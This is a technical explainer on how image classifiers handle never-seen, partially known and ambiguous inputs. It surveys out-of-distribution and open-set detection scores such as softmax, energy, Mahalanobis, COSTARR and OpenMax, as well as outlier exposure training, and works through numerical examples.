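# Image classifiers facing never-seen, partially known and ambiguous inputs

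## What an image classifier computes and which inputs strain it

An image classifier is a program that assigns pictures to classes. Its developers choose the classes, gather many labelled photographs of each, and train the program until its answers on those photographs match the labels. Doctors use classifiers to help read scans, and ecologists use them to count the insects in a stream.

Most of these programs are built on the assumption that the listed classes are the only ones that exist. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, calls this the closed-set assumption. It rarely holds in real use. Some pictures show an object that belongs to no listed class (never-seen inputs), some show a listed object that looks unusual or a close relative of one (partially known inputs), and some fit two listed classes about equally well (ambiguous inputs). This report uses these categories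 to keep different errors apart, but they are not a standard taxonomy.

### From pixels to an answer

A small classifier might choose among three classes, called its known classes: dog, wolf and horse. A photograph of a dog enters as a grid of pixels, commonly 224 by 224 with three colour values per pixel, or about 150,000 numbers. A neural network transforms these numbers, layer by layer, into a much shorter list called features, which the final classification layer takes as input. One example network in Dietterich (2021), *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence*, has 384 features. Training shapes the features so that they separate the labelled images by class.

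The final layer holds one set of weights per class. It multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, which gives each class a raw score, the logit. Suppose the dog photograph gets logits of 4 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for horse. A function called softmax turns these into positive numbers that sum to one. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

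probability of class k = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit) over all classes

Here the three exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each by this sum gives about 0.94 for dog, 0.05 for wolf and 0.02 for horse (they add up to 1.01 because of rounding). The classifier outputs the class with the largest number, dog.

At best, the 0.94 is the probability that the picture shows a dog, given that it shows a dog, a wolf or a horse. The three probabilities must sum to one, so any probability that dog loses goes to wolf or horse, and none can go to "none of these". Softmax also depends only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 0, −3 and −4 would produce exactly the same three probabilities, even though every class scored lower.

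Training pushes the probabilities further towards 0 and 1. The usual training penalty, cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the labelled class, which for our photograph is about 0.07. The label is normally what Valdenegro-Toro calls a hard label, with 1 for dog and 0 for everything else. (A soft label, say 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, would leave some room for doubt.) No finite logits bring the loss to zero against a hard label, so widening the gap between the right logit and the wrong ones always reduces it further. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) proves that the loss approaches zero as the gap grows, whether the right logit rises or the wrong ones fall.

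Doubling the logits to 8, 2 and 0 leaves the answer as dog, but raises its probability to 0.997 and lowers the loss from 0.07 to 0.003. *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (2022) traces overconfidence to this effect, since training can keep lowering the loss on correctly classified images just by enlarging the logits. According to *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022), the pressure to enlarge them continues even after the classification error has reached zero. Training with one label per image therefore rewards near-certainty about a single class, even on photographs that would make a careful person hesitate, and gives no reward for declining to choose.

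### Four images that need different responses

An image of an aeroplane is a never-seen input for the same classifier, because the object belongs to no known class and has little in common with any of them. The right response is to refuse the input, which means outputting no class and perhaps handing the image to a person.

An input can be partially known in two ways. It may show a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a line drawing of a dog given to a classifier trained only on photographs. The drawing has no fur and the wrong colours and textures, but the classifier should still label it a dog. Or the input may show a new class that resembles known ones, such as a coyote given to a classifier trained on dogs and wolves but not coyotes. The coyote's coat, muzzle and legs all match things the network has learned to associate with dogs and wolves, but both labels are wrong. The classifier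 should refuse to label it, or fall back on a broader class such as "canine" if its developers have provided one.

An image is ambiguous when even a perfect expert would give more than one class a real probability of being right. The standard example is a husky, which *Flexible Visual Recognition by Evidential Modeling of Confusion and Ignorance* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also uses. A photograph of a husky taken from far away, in snow, may not contain the details anyone would need to tell it from a wolf. The useful output is then both candidates, "dog or wolf", which still rules out other classes such as horse.

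Suppose a designer tries to cover all this with one warning light, which comes on whenever the highest softmax probability falls below 0.8. What should the system do when it lights up? If it refuses, it handles the coyote well, throws away a perfectly good partial answer about the husky, and probably rejects the drawing, whose top class may be right at a modest 0.7. If it outputs the two leading classes instead, the husky comes out well and the coyote becomes "dog or wolf", which is false twice over. Moving the threshold does not help, since the probabilities can be identical. A husky with logits of 3, 3 and 0 and a coyote with logits of 0, 0 and −3 both end up at 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. (These logits are invented, but nothing in softmax prevents them.)

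An input can be "uncertain" because it is unclear which known class it belongs to (label uncertainty) or whether it belongs to any known class. Fan and colleagues build this distinction into the output, which is a set containing one class, several, or none if the system rejects the input. They estimate the two kinds of uncertainty separately, as confusion and ignorance.

*Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella, 2022) illustrates why the kind of input matters with a system that looks for cancer in ultrasound images. If a patient has a type of implant that the training images hardly covered, the system should ask a human expert, whose label can also be used for later training. If an image is ordinary but doesn't contain enough information to tell whether the patient has cancer, more expert attention to it would not help, and the system should report a probability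 so that the patient can decide about further tests. If the input is not an ultrasound image at all, even a probability would be meaningless, and the system should raise an alert.

The same researchers tested which images a single uncertainty signal picks out. The signal was entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax probabilities spread over the classes. They ran a classifier on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and took the 300 with the highest entropy. They judged only 18 of these to be even potentially ambiguous. Some of the rest were not valid digits, and others were clear digits on which the network had failed to favour one class. They note that the selection was subjective, but the count would have to be much higher for entropy to look like a detector of ambiguity.

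### What researchers call these inputs

An image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is drawn from a different distribution than the training images. The term covers two kinds of change. Covariate shift changes how images look but not their correct labels. Semantic shift introduces classes that were absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) illustrates both with a self-driving car whose vision system learned to recognise cars by day. Seeing cars at night is a covariate shift, and seeing a bicycle for the first time is a semantic shift.

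| Image | Kind of input | Right response | Usual research terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | Never-seen | Refuse | Semantic shift, far OOD |
| Dog in a line drawing | Partially known: known class, unfamiliar form | Dog | Covariate shift |
| Coyote | Partially known: new class resembling known ones | Refuse, or "canine" | Semantic shift, near OOD |
| Husky that could be a wolf | Ambiguous | Dog or wolf | None of these; label uncertainty |

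Researchers disagree a good deal about the categories in these columns, most clearly for the line drawing. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large comparison of detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) count altered images of known classes as in-distribution, reasoning that a blurry dog is still a dog. Valdenegro-Toro counts dogs that look very different from the training dogs as out-of-distribution, including breeds missing from the training data, and also classifies new classes as covariate shift, a term most others reserve for changes in appearance.

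Formal definitions of semantic shift also conflict. Wang and colleagues at one point define it as a change in the labels while the distribution of images stays fixed. This doesn't easily fit a coyote, which brings new images as well as a new label. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, let the images change together with the labels, which fits the coyote better.

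Most image classifiers should recognise a drawing of a familiar class. But Yang and colleagues point to high-risk uses, such as medical imaging, where developers may want the system to reject anything that departs from the training images, even if it belongs to a familiar class.

Two research fields, open-set recognition and OOD detection, study new classes. In open-set recognition, a classifier must sort the known classes correctly and reject the unknown ones. Mainstream OOD detection has the same goal, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two fields tackle one problem but test it differently. In Dietterich's example, an open-set test uses a classifier trained on the digits 1 to 5 and adds the other five digits at test time. An OOD test uses a classifier trained on all ten digits and adds Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The clothing is usually easier to detect because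 its overall image statistics differ from those of the digits. It is also a less realistic threat, since a postal-code reader is unlikely to receive pictures of clothing.

Dietterich describes a classifier for 54 classes of freshwater invertebrates that was about 90% accurate on those classes. However, the United States alone has some 1,200 species of freshwater insects, and field samples also contain leaves and small rocks, so the classifier can receive inputs that belong to none of the 54 classes. With the threshold set so that missed novelties and false alarms were equally frequent, the error rate for separating new classes from the 54 was roughly 20% in 2011. Dietterich judged the classifier unusable until someone solved that problem.

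The terms near and far OOD describe how distant a new class is from the known ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) gives dog and wolf as a near pair. Some researchers prefer more than two levels. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (2026) nests the known classes inside progressively broader categories, with images unrelated to the task at the outermost level, so that a system can reject an input at one level and still accept it at a broader one. Such a system would reject the coyote as a known class but accept it as a canine.

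### How to score a detector

Most methods for detecting new classes compute a novelty score for each image and treat the image as new if its score is above a threshold. Papers throughout the literature use two measures of how well this works, and a toy example shows how much the two can differ.

A test set might contain 20 images of known classes and 5 of new ones. Eighteen of the known images get a novelty score of 0.1, one gets 0.5, and one, perhaps a badly lit dog, gets 0.8. The new images score 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

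AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random new image scores higher than a random known one, with ties counting half. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The five new images and 20 known images here form 100 pairs. The new images at 0.3 and 0.4 each score higher than 18 known images, those at 0.6 and 0.7 each score higher than 19, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all 20. The new image therefore has the higher score in 94 of the 100 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.94.

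*In or Out?* (2023) defines FPR at 95 (FPR stands for false positive rate) as the share of new-class images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of known-class images. The threshold must be 0.5 to accept 19 of the 20 known images, and it then also accepts the new images at 0.3 and 0.4. FPR at 95 is therefore 2 out of 5, or 40%, for a detector whose AUROC looked excellent. If the known image at 0.5 had scored 0.2 instead, AUROC would have risen only slightly, to 0.96, while FPR at 95 would have fallen to zero. Having so few images exaggerates the change, but the example shows why a single summary number can mislead.

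Figures from different papers are not always comparable. Unlike the first definition, the one used by Zhang and colleagues and by Dietterich requires the detector to catch 95% of the new images and reports the share of known images that it wrongly flags. In the toy example, the detector must catch all five new images, and it then also flags two known ones. This gives a figure of 10%, compared with 40% under the first definition. AUROC is the same under either convention.

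Uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong for individual inputs even when the AUROC is high. When Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on the clothing pictures, entropy separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97. But the network assigned very low uncertainty to some garments and high uncertainty to some malformed but genuine digits.

AUROC can also be used to check whether near OOD is harder to detect than far OOD, but the answer depends on how the test sets are grouped. For classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in ten and a hundred classes, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by meaning. Other everyday objects counted as near, and digits, textures and scenery counted as far. With the simplest novelty score, a low top softmax probability, the CIFAR-10 classifier reached 0.88 on the near group and 0.91 on the far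 group, as expected. The CIFAR-100 classifier did slightly better on the near group, with 0.80 against 0.78. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, they found no clear way to sort by meaning, so they grouped the test sets by how poorly detectors performed on them. This grouping partly explains why the ImageNet classifier scored lower on the near group, at 0.76, than on the far group, at 0.85.

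## Why classifiers answer confidently about objects they have never seen

A classifier that must choose among dog, wolf and horse will give one of those labels to an aeroplane. Its top probability is often far above the one third that an even split would give, so a threshold on that probability can miss the mistake. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers. Its top probability averaged 0.80 on the house numbers, where an even split would give 0.10, and 0.95 on test images of the ten classes.

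### Softmax ignores the level of the logits

Suppose the aeroplane gets logits of −6 for dog, −9 for wolf and −10 for horse. All three are low, so the network has found little evidence for any class. Softmax still gives dog a probability of 0.94, as it did for the dog photograph with logits of 4, 1 and 0, because the gaps are the same. Adding any constant b to every logit multiplies every exponential by exp(b), and the factor cancels:

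exp(logit of k + b) / sum of exp(logit + b) = exp(logit of k) / sum of exp(logit)

Using the largest logit as the score would distinguish 4 from −6, but *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives a reason to doubt that trained networks produce logits like −6, −9 and −10. Dietterich and Guyer started training from weights near zero and used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Each feature's weights then added up to almost exactly zero across the classes. The logits of any image therefore also add up to about zero, apart from any constants the final layer adds, so they cannot all be strongly negative. Weak evidence instead moves all the logits towards zero, which shrinks the gaps between them and makes the softmax probabilities more even.

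The experiments are also mixed on whether restoring the level of the logits, which softmax discards, makes a better detector. When Dietterich and Guyer trained on ten CIFAR-100 classes and tested on ten others, the largest logit reached an AUROC of 0.757 and the largest softmax probability 0.726. In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) usually found the reverse on networks trained on ImageNet. With the widely used ResNet-50 network, the largest logit scored 0.729 and the largest probability 0.768 on NINCO, a set of images chosen to contain no ImageNet class.

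Any single confidence number discards much more than the level. Shin and Kim (2026) point out in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that in ViT-B/16, a network with 768 features, small changes to the features in 767 of 768 independent directions barely affect the top probability. Their paper is about known objects that get the wrong label, but the geometry is the same for any image and any smooth score. Replacing softmax with another such score therefore only changes which directions barely affect the result.

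### Confidence far from the training data

Between layers, many networks apply a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein and colleagues proved that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number makes such a network assign nearly 100% confidence to some class.

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as none of them switches, the rest of the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. The possible on-off patterns divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions, each with its own linear functions. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and later return to it. If we multiply every pixel by a growing number α, the input therefore crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last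 one for good. From there on,

logit of class k = α × s_k + c_k

where the slope s_k and the constant c_k no longer change. The class with the largest slope pulls ahead of the others by a gap that grows in proportion to α, and its probability approaches one. With slopes of 0.4, 0.1 and 0 and no constants, the probability of dog is 0.94 at α = 10, 0.997 at α = 20 and 0.9999997 at α = 50. Dividing all logits by a fixed number, a common way to reduce overconfidence, only delays this.

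The theorem covers networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or a close variant and the usual pooling steps. It requires that no two classes have identical linear parts within a region, a condition that a normally trained network would almost always meet. The result then holds in every direction except those in which two classes tie for the largest slope. The architecture matters as much as softmax does. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, which computes its logits from distances between the input and the training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities far from those examples.

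Natural images do not lie in this far region, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, usually rescaled to 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They tested how much scaling is needed for high confidence by multiplying random noise until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, which in most cases pushed pixels out of the valid range. After they forced the values back into range, the networks still gave more than 98% of these images a top probability above 0.95. Extremely confident errors therefore exist among valid images, although the ones found in this test are distorted noise.

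*Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) attributes the popularity of this explanation to two-dimensional diagrams. When an input has only two numbers, the easiest way to make an unusual input is to increase the numbers in an ordinary one, but an unfamiliar photograph is unusual because of what it shows, not because its pixel values are larger.

Moving away from the training images in other ways often lowers confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) tested networks on eight datasets with changes such as added noise, rotation and drawings in place of photographs. As the inputs became easier to distinguish from the training data, the predictions drifted towards the best answer the network could give without using the input, which for a classifier is each class's share of the training labels.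 The features shrank in the later layers, so constants stored in the network determined most of the output. Images deliberately altered to fool the network were an exception. These tests mostly changed the appearance of known classes, so they are only indirect evidence about an aeroplane.

Newer architectures weaken the ReLU argument further. Many include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one such step keeps the expected output bounded however far the input is from the training data. The proof covers infinitely wide networks trained to predict a number by minimising squared error. Even if it carried over to classifiers, bounded outputs could still produce very confident predictions, since logits of 8, 2 and 0 give the top class a probability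 of 0.997.

### What training leaves out of the features

Training reinforces only features that help separate the known classes. If the training images show horses and dogs but nothing with wings, a classifier can lower its loss by detecting hooves but not by detecting wings. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) makes the same point about object detectors, which locate objects as well as classify them: training does not push the layers built only for the known classes to preserve what distinguishes an unknown object.

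The aeroplane can still activate the features that remain. If most of the training wolves stood in snow, a feature that responds to snow would help to separate wolves from horses, and an aeroplane on a snowy runway would activate it. *DCAC* (2026) reports a pattern that fits this. It compares new-class images that ResNet-50 assigned to the same known class, some with high confidence and some with low. The high-confidence and low-confidence images resembled each other more than the low-confidence images resembled genuine images of that class. The paper offers shared backgrounds as one explanation.

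Unfamiliar images can trigger a network's learned features haphazardly. In *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026) gave two ImageNet networks 100 microscopy images and 100 pictures of rangoli, a South Asian decorative art made of geometric and floral patterns. Neither is an ImageNet class. Images of cats, dogs or cars produced fairly consistent features within each group, but the rangoli and microscopy images did not, and the networks assigned them many unrelated labels. The samples were small, and microscopy images may simply vary more than images of cats do.

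Discarding features that don't help separate the known classes also has the benefit of usually making the classifier less confident about new objects. A new object rarely contains the patterns that distinguish the known classes, so it tends to activate the remaining features weakly or in odd combinations, which usually lowers the softmax probability. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits reduced to 9 by 9 black or white pixels, then ran about 100 million random patterns through it. The patterns it classified most confidently all looked somewhat like digits.

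The same researchers estimated how much each problem lowers AUROC. They trained a network on each of five collections of small images and used the other four as new inputs. Entropy, the uncertainty signal from the previous section, reached a mean AUROC of 0.884. A density estimate, which measures how common an image's features are among the training features, reached 0.926. They attribute the difference of 0.042 to new images that softmax classifies confidently even though their features lie away from the training data, and to known images that are legitimately uncertain. They attribute the remaining 0.074, the gap to a perfect score of 1, to overlap, where new and known images have nearly the same features. For the network trained on CIFAR-100, overlap accounted for a loss of 0.175 and the other problem for only 0.020.

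These figures depend on the density estimate, because any flaw in it counts as overlap. Still, they suggest that overlapping features are a bigger problem than runaway confidence. Networks pretrained on ImageNet showed almost no overlap, but they were tested on pairs of subjects as different as satellite pictures and pets, which may have made the task easier.

### Detecting what is missing

Dietterich and Guyer use the weak response to new objects to explain why detectors based on the largest logit can identify them. Their familiarity hypothesis holds that these detectors succeed mainly because familiar features are absent, not because new ones are present. For example, fur and a muzzle raise the dog logit. An aeroplane has neither, so its largest logit tends to stay low even if the network doesn't respond to its wings.

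In a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes, images of those classes had about ten active features (activation above 1), while images of the other four classes had about six.

To find out whether the missing activity came from the object or the background, they used PASCAL VOC, a collection in which people have outlined the objects. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dog and train, adding many ImageNet photographs, and held out seven others, including cat and bus. They then blurred the object in each test image and left the background sharp. If a feature's activation changed, the feature had to depend on the object. (The reverse doesn't follow, because the object's outline survives the blur.)

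On the new-class image with the lowest top logit, the object-related features contributed about 7.5 less in total than they did on average on known images of the predicted class. Features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class accounted for 6.2 of this shortfall. Another 1.1 came from features that become active when the object is missing and count against the class. Across all 857 new-class images, the features in favour of the class accounted for virtually all the variation in the novelty score. On the new images scored as least novel, these features contributed more than they did on an average known image, which is the pattern that accidental triggering produces.

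One prediction of the hypothesis was that the largest logit should beat the Mahalanobis distance. This distance measures how far an image's features are from the nearest class average, and it includes all features, whether or not they are relevant to that class. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Test (known classes / new classes) | Largest logit | Largest softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
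|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 / 10) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet (6 / 4) | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easier new classes (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, harder new classes (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

The prediction held in every test, but it may not hold for other kinds of test. Pearce and colleagues' density estimate also uses all the features, yet it beat softmax. Their new images came from unrelated collections, whereas Dietterich and Guyer held out classes from the same collection. Distances may therefore work better on never-seen inputs than this table suggests.

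The researchers' second prediction was that hiding a known object would make it look new to the classifier. Blurring the known objects lowered the PASCAL classifier's AUROC for separating known from new classes from only 0.67 to 0.54, close to chance. They also predicted that training on extra classes would help by producing more informative features. Adding 80 other CIFAR-100 classes to the ten known ones raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886, even though the score still used only the ten known logits. This is weaker support for the hypothesis, since better features should help under almost any theory of detection.

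The hypothesis implies that a classifier will miss a new object beside a familiar one. If a dog stands next to the aeroplane, the dog activates the usual dog features and the largest logit is high. Dietterich and Guyer did not test this case because they removed images with several objects from their PASCAL data, but they suggest locating each object first and scoring it separately. They also expect that an attacker could hide a new object by altering the image just enough to raise one logit. A coyote would be hard to detect as new even without an attacker, because it shares many features with dogs and wolves.

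They suspect that the limitation is inherent in learning from examples. As a parallel, they cite a 1970 experiment in which kittens raised among only vertical or only horizontal stripes later ignored a rod held in the direction they had never seen.

### What small weights hide

Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest why the largest logit reflects only familiar features. Each class gives many features a weight close to zero, so they add almost nothing to its logit. This helps to classify known objects, since features that matter only for horses should not affect the dog logit. But the small weights also hide unusual activity that could reveal a new object. They call this explanation the attenuation hypothesis, and conclude that a detector should use the features both before and after weighting.

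Suppose a network has four features and computes its dog logit by weighting them 1, 1, 0 and 0. A typical dog has features of 2, 2, 0 and 0, which gives a logit of 4. An aeroplane with features of 2, 2, 3 and 3 gets the same logit, because the two features that differ have zero weight. The aeroplane has every feature that the dog has, so a test for missing features can't detect it.

Their method, COSTARR, joins the raw features and the weighted features into one list and compares it with the average list for the predicted class. It measures the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists have the same proportions:

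COSTARR score = largest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 × (1 + cosine similarity) / 2

If the typical dog serves as the average, the dog's similarity to it is 1 and the aeroplane's is 0.69. The aeroplane's score is 16% lower than the dog's, despite the equal logits. A real example compares known images from one ImageNet class with 40 of the new-class images most confidently assigned to it. The two groups are hard to separate by logit, with averages of 8.96 for the known images and 8.14 for the new ones, but their average COSTARR scores were 0.65 and 0.37.

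COSTARR was tested on five networks trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Among the methods run in the same tests, it had the highest AUROC on NINCO with every network, leading the next best by 0.011 to 0.048. With ResNet-50 it reached 0.816, against 0.768 for the largest softmax probability. On a collection of textures, however, COSTARR scored 0.905, below the published ResNet-50 result of 0.970 for another method, COMBOOD.

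These results are stronger evidence for the method than for the hypothesis. To check whether both kinds of feature are necessary, the researchers left the logit out and compared versions that used raw features, weighted features or both. They scored each version with a measure that rewards both classifying known images correctly and rejecting new ones. Using both kinds of feature beat raw features alone by at most 0.025, and by 0.001 or less with Hiera-H, one of the newer networks. Most of the benefit seems to come from comparing raw features with the average for the predicted class.

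COSTARR also doesn't require new objects to have weaker features, the premise of the familiarity hypothesis. An earlier method, PostMax, relies on new objects having stronger features. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that neither pattern holds consistently across networks and classes.

A score computed from the final features cannot use information that those features lack. If nothing in the network responds to wings, COSTARR will also score an aeroplane as a dog when it happens to trigger the dog features. For object detectors, *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* recommends using features from an earlier layer, before the part of the network built only for the known classes.

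Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, look for novelty in the image's pixels. They use a type of network whose whole calculation for an image can be written as a single linear map, and they base a novelty score on the part of the image that the map leaves unexplained because it does not align with it. Adding this score to a familiarity score reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult tests. On photographs of manufactured goods with defects, where a scratch adds something new but leaves almost every familiar feature in place, the combination reached an AUROC of 0.893. The strongest earlier general method reached 0.879, though a method specialised for defects reached 0.991.

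## Scores and training methods that detect never-seen objects

Most detectors of new objects compute a novelty score from the logits or features of a trained classifier, leaving the network unchanged. Other methods change the training, usually by adding pictures of things outside the known classes. For a classifier of dogs, wolves and horses, both approaches are much better at detecting aeroplanes than coyotes.

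### Scores from the logits

The simplest detector uses the largest softmax probability and treats an image as new if this number is low. The reasoning is that a network should hesitate over an object it has never learned. The largest logit and the energy score work from the same logits but keep their overall level, which softmax cancels out. The energy score takes the logarithm of the sum by which softmax divides:

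energy = −log( sum of exp(logit) over all classes )

A high energy suggests a new object. The table below leaves out the energy's minus sign, so low values suggest new objects in every column.

| Image (logits) | Largest softmax probability | Largest logit | Log-sum of exponentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (4, 1, 0) | 0.94 | 4 | 4.07 |
| Aeroplane (−6, −9, −10) | 0.94 | −6 | −5.93 |
| Husky (3, 3, 0) | 0.49 | 3 | 3.72 |
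| Coyote (0, 0, −3) | 0.49 | 0 | 0.72 |

The other two scores separate the aeroplane from the dog and the coyote from the husky, while softmax separates neither pair. However, these logits are invented, and the previous section gave a reason to doubt that trained networks often make all their logits strongly negative.

The three scores are closely related:

log of the largest softmax probability = largest logit − log-sum of exponentials

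For the dog this is 4 − 4.07 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.94. The log-sum is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 1.1 for three classes and 6.9 for a thousand. The two scores therefore often rank images alike. They differ most when many classes have similar logits, because energy includes all of them.

Cross-entropy training doesn't ensure that the sum in the energy score reflects how common an image is in the training data, although the score's supporters interpret it as a rough measure of this. The loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so a network could add 10 to every logit of one image without changing the loss. Wang and colleagues found that known images usually produce larger features than new ones, and suggest that this is why the largest-logit and energy scores did well across their tests.

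The training method can make a score worse at detecting never-seen objects. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, lowered the energy score's average AUROC on six collections of new images from 0.945 to 0.835. The AUROC of the largest softmax probability fell less, from 0.934 to 0.878, which made it the better of the two scores after Mixup training.

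Some newer methods edit the features before computing the energy. ReAct caps unusually large features, and ASH sets most features to zero and keeps the strongest.

### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis distance from the previous section compares an image's features with each class average. For class c, its square is

(h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

where h is the image's list of features, μ_c is the average list for the class, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes. The novelty score is the smallest of these values over all classes.

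The inverse of Σ gives more weight to deviations in features that vary little among known images. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that differs from the dog average by 2 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (2 / 2)² = 1. If it differs by 2 in only the second, the squared distance is (2 / 0.5)² = 16.

With hundreds of features, harmless deviations can add up and hide the ones that matter. Relative Mahalanobis distance is designed to correct for this by subtracting the distance to the average of all training images, whatever their class. Mahalanobis++ rescales every feature vector to the same length before measuring distances.

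Nearest-neighbour distance rescales each image's features to the same length, then measures the distance to the k-th closest training image, where the developer chooses k. Because it doesn't use class averages, it helps when a class has several distinct forms. If half the training dogs face the camera and half stand sideways, the average dog may lie between the two groups, where there are no dogs. An aeroplane whose features land there could be close enough to the average to look typical, even though it is far from any actual dog. However, the system must store the training features and search them for every new image.

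ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines features and logits. Training features vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and ViM measures the length r of whatever part of an image's features lies outside them. It multiplies r by a constant a, chosen so that on training images the result is on average as large as the largest logit. It then treats this number as the logit of one extra class:

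ViM score = exp(a × r) / ( exp(a × r) + sum of exp(logit) )

An image of a dog with logits of 4, 1 and 0 and an extra logit of 4 scores 0.48. An image of an aeroplane with the same three logits but an extra logit of 7 scores 0.95. Any score computed from only the first three logits would be the same for both images.

### OpenMax and the "unknown" output

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) introduced OpenMax, an early attempt to give a deep network an "unknown" output. OpenMax doesn't require unknown objects for training the network, though Bendale and Boult suggest using a sample of them to tune its settings.

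OpenMax averages the logits of each class's correctly classified training images, which gives a typical pattern of logits across all classes. Great white sharks, for instance, also get fairly high logits for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. OpenMax then measures how far each class's training images lie from their average pattern and fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the 20 largest distances.

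For a new image, OpenMax takes the ten classes with the highest logits. It uses the fitted distributions to convert the image's distance from each class into a probability that the image is an outlier for that class. It then removes a corresponding share of the class's logit, with smaller shares for lower-ranked classes, and adds it to the logit for "unknown". Finally, it applies softmax over the known classes and "unknown".

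Suppose a classifier gives an image of an aeroplane logits of 4 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for horse, and the image's probability of being an outlier among dogs is 0.9. If OpenMax revises only the top class, it moves 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 from the dog logit to "unknown". The dog logit falls to 0.4, and "unknown" gets a probability of 0.88. The system rejects the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning class's probability is too low.

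Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, using 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 from classes that ImageNet had dropped, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns built to get confident labels. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It was especially good at rejecting the fooling images, though these are a rather artificial threat. Bendale and Boult acknowledged that it would probably accept close variants of known classes, since an unknown kind of shark, for example, produces nearly the same logits as a known kind.

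### Training on examples of other objects

Outlier exposure trains the classifier on an additional collection of images from outside the known classes. The network still learns to label the known images, but on the outliers it must spread its probability evenly. With K known classes, the loss is

average of −log p(correct class) over known images + α × average of −(1/K) × sum of log p(class k) over outliers

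where α sets the weight of the second part. For three classes, an outlier with softmax probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02 adds 2.40 before weighting. An even split adds 1.10, the lowest possible value. After training, the detector uses an ordinary score such as the largest softmax probability. The hope is that the network will also be unsure about objects that were not among the outliers.

Wang and colleagues tested this hope in a wider comparison of methods from OOD detection and open-set recognition. Methods that did well on one field's tests usually did well on the other's. On small images, outlier exposure was the best training method. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and 300,000 varied images as outliers, it raised the average AUROC of the largest-logit score from 0.944 to 0.986 on six unrelated image collections, and from 0.903 to 0.936 on four open-set tests.

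The advantage of outlier exposure mostly disappeared at a larger scale. The researchers trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and on collections of birds, cars and aircraft, and tested each on an easier and a harder group of new classes. With the largest logit as the score, AUROC averaged 0.84 over these eight tests after ordinary training. It averaged 0.81 when the outliers came from Places, a collection of scenes, and 0.74 with YFCC15M, a collection of 15 million web photographs. Outlier exposure with Places helped slightly on ImageNet, where it raised AUROC from 0.803 to 0.824 on the easier classes, but it lowered AUROC from 0.883 to 0.792 on the easier bird classes.

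They attribute the reversal to how closely the outliers resembled the new test images. In the small-image tests, the training images closest to a new image were usually outliers. In the larger tests they often weren't, and detection got worse as the distance between outliers and test images grew. A developer who uses outlier exposure therefore has to guess which new objects the classifier will meet.

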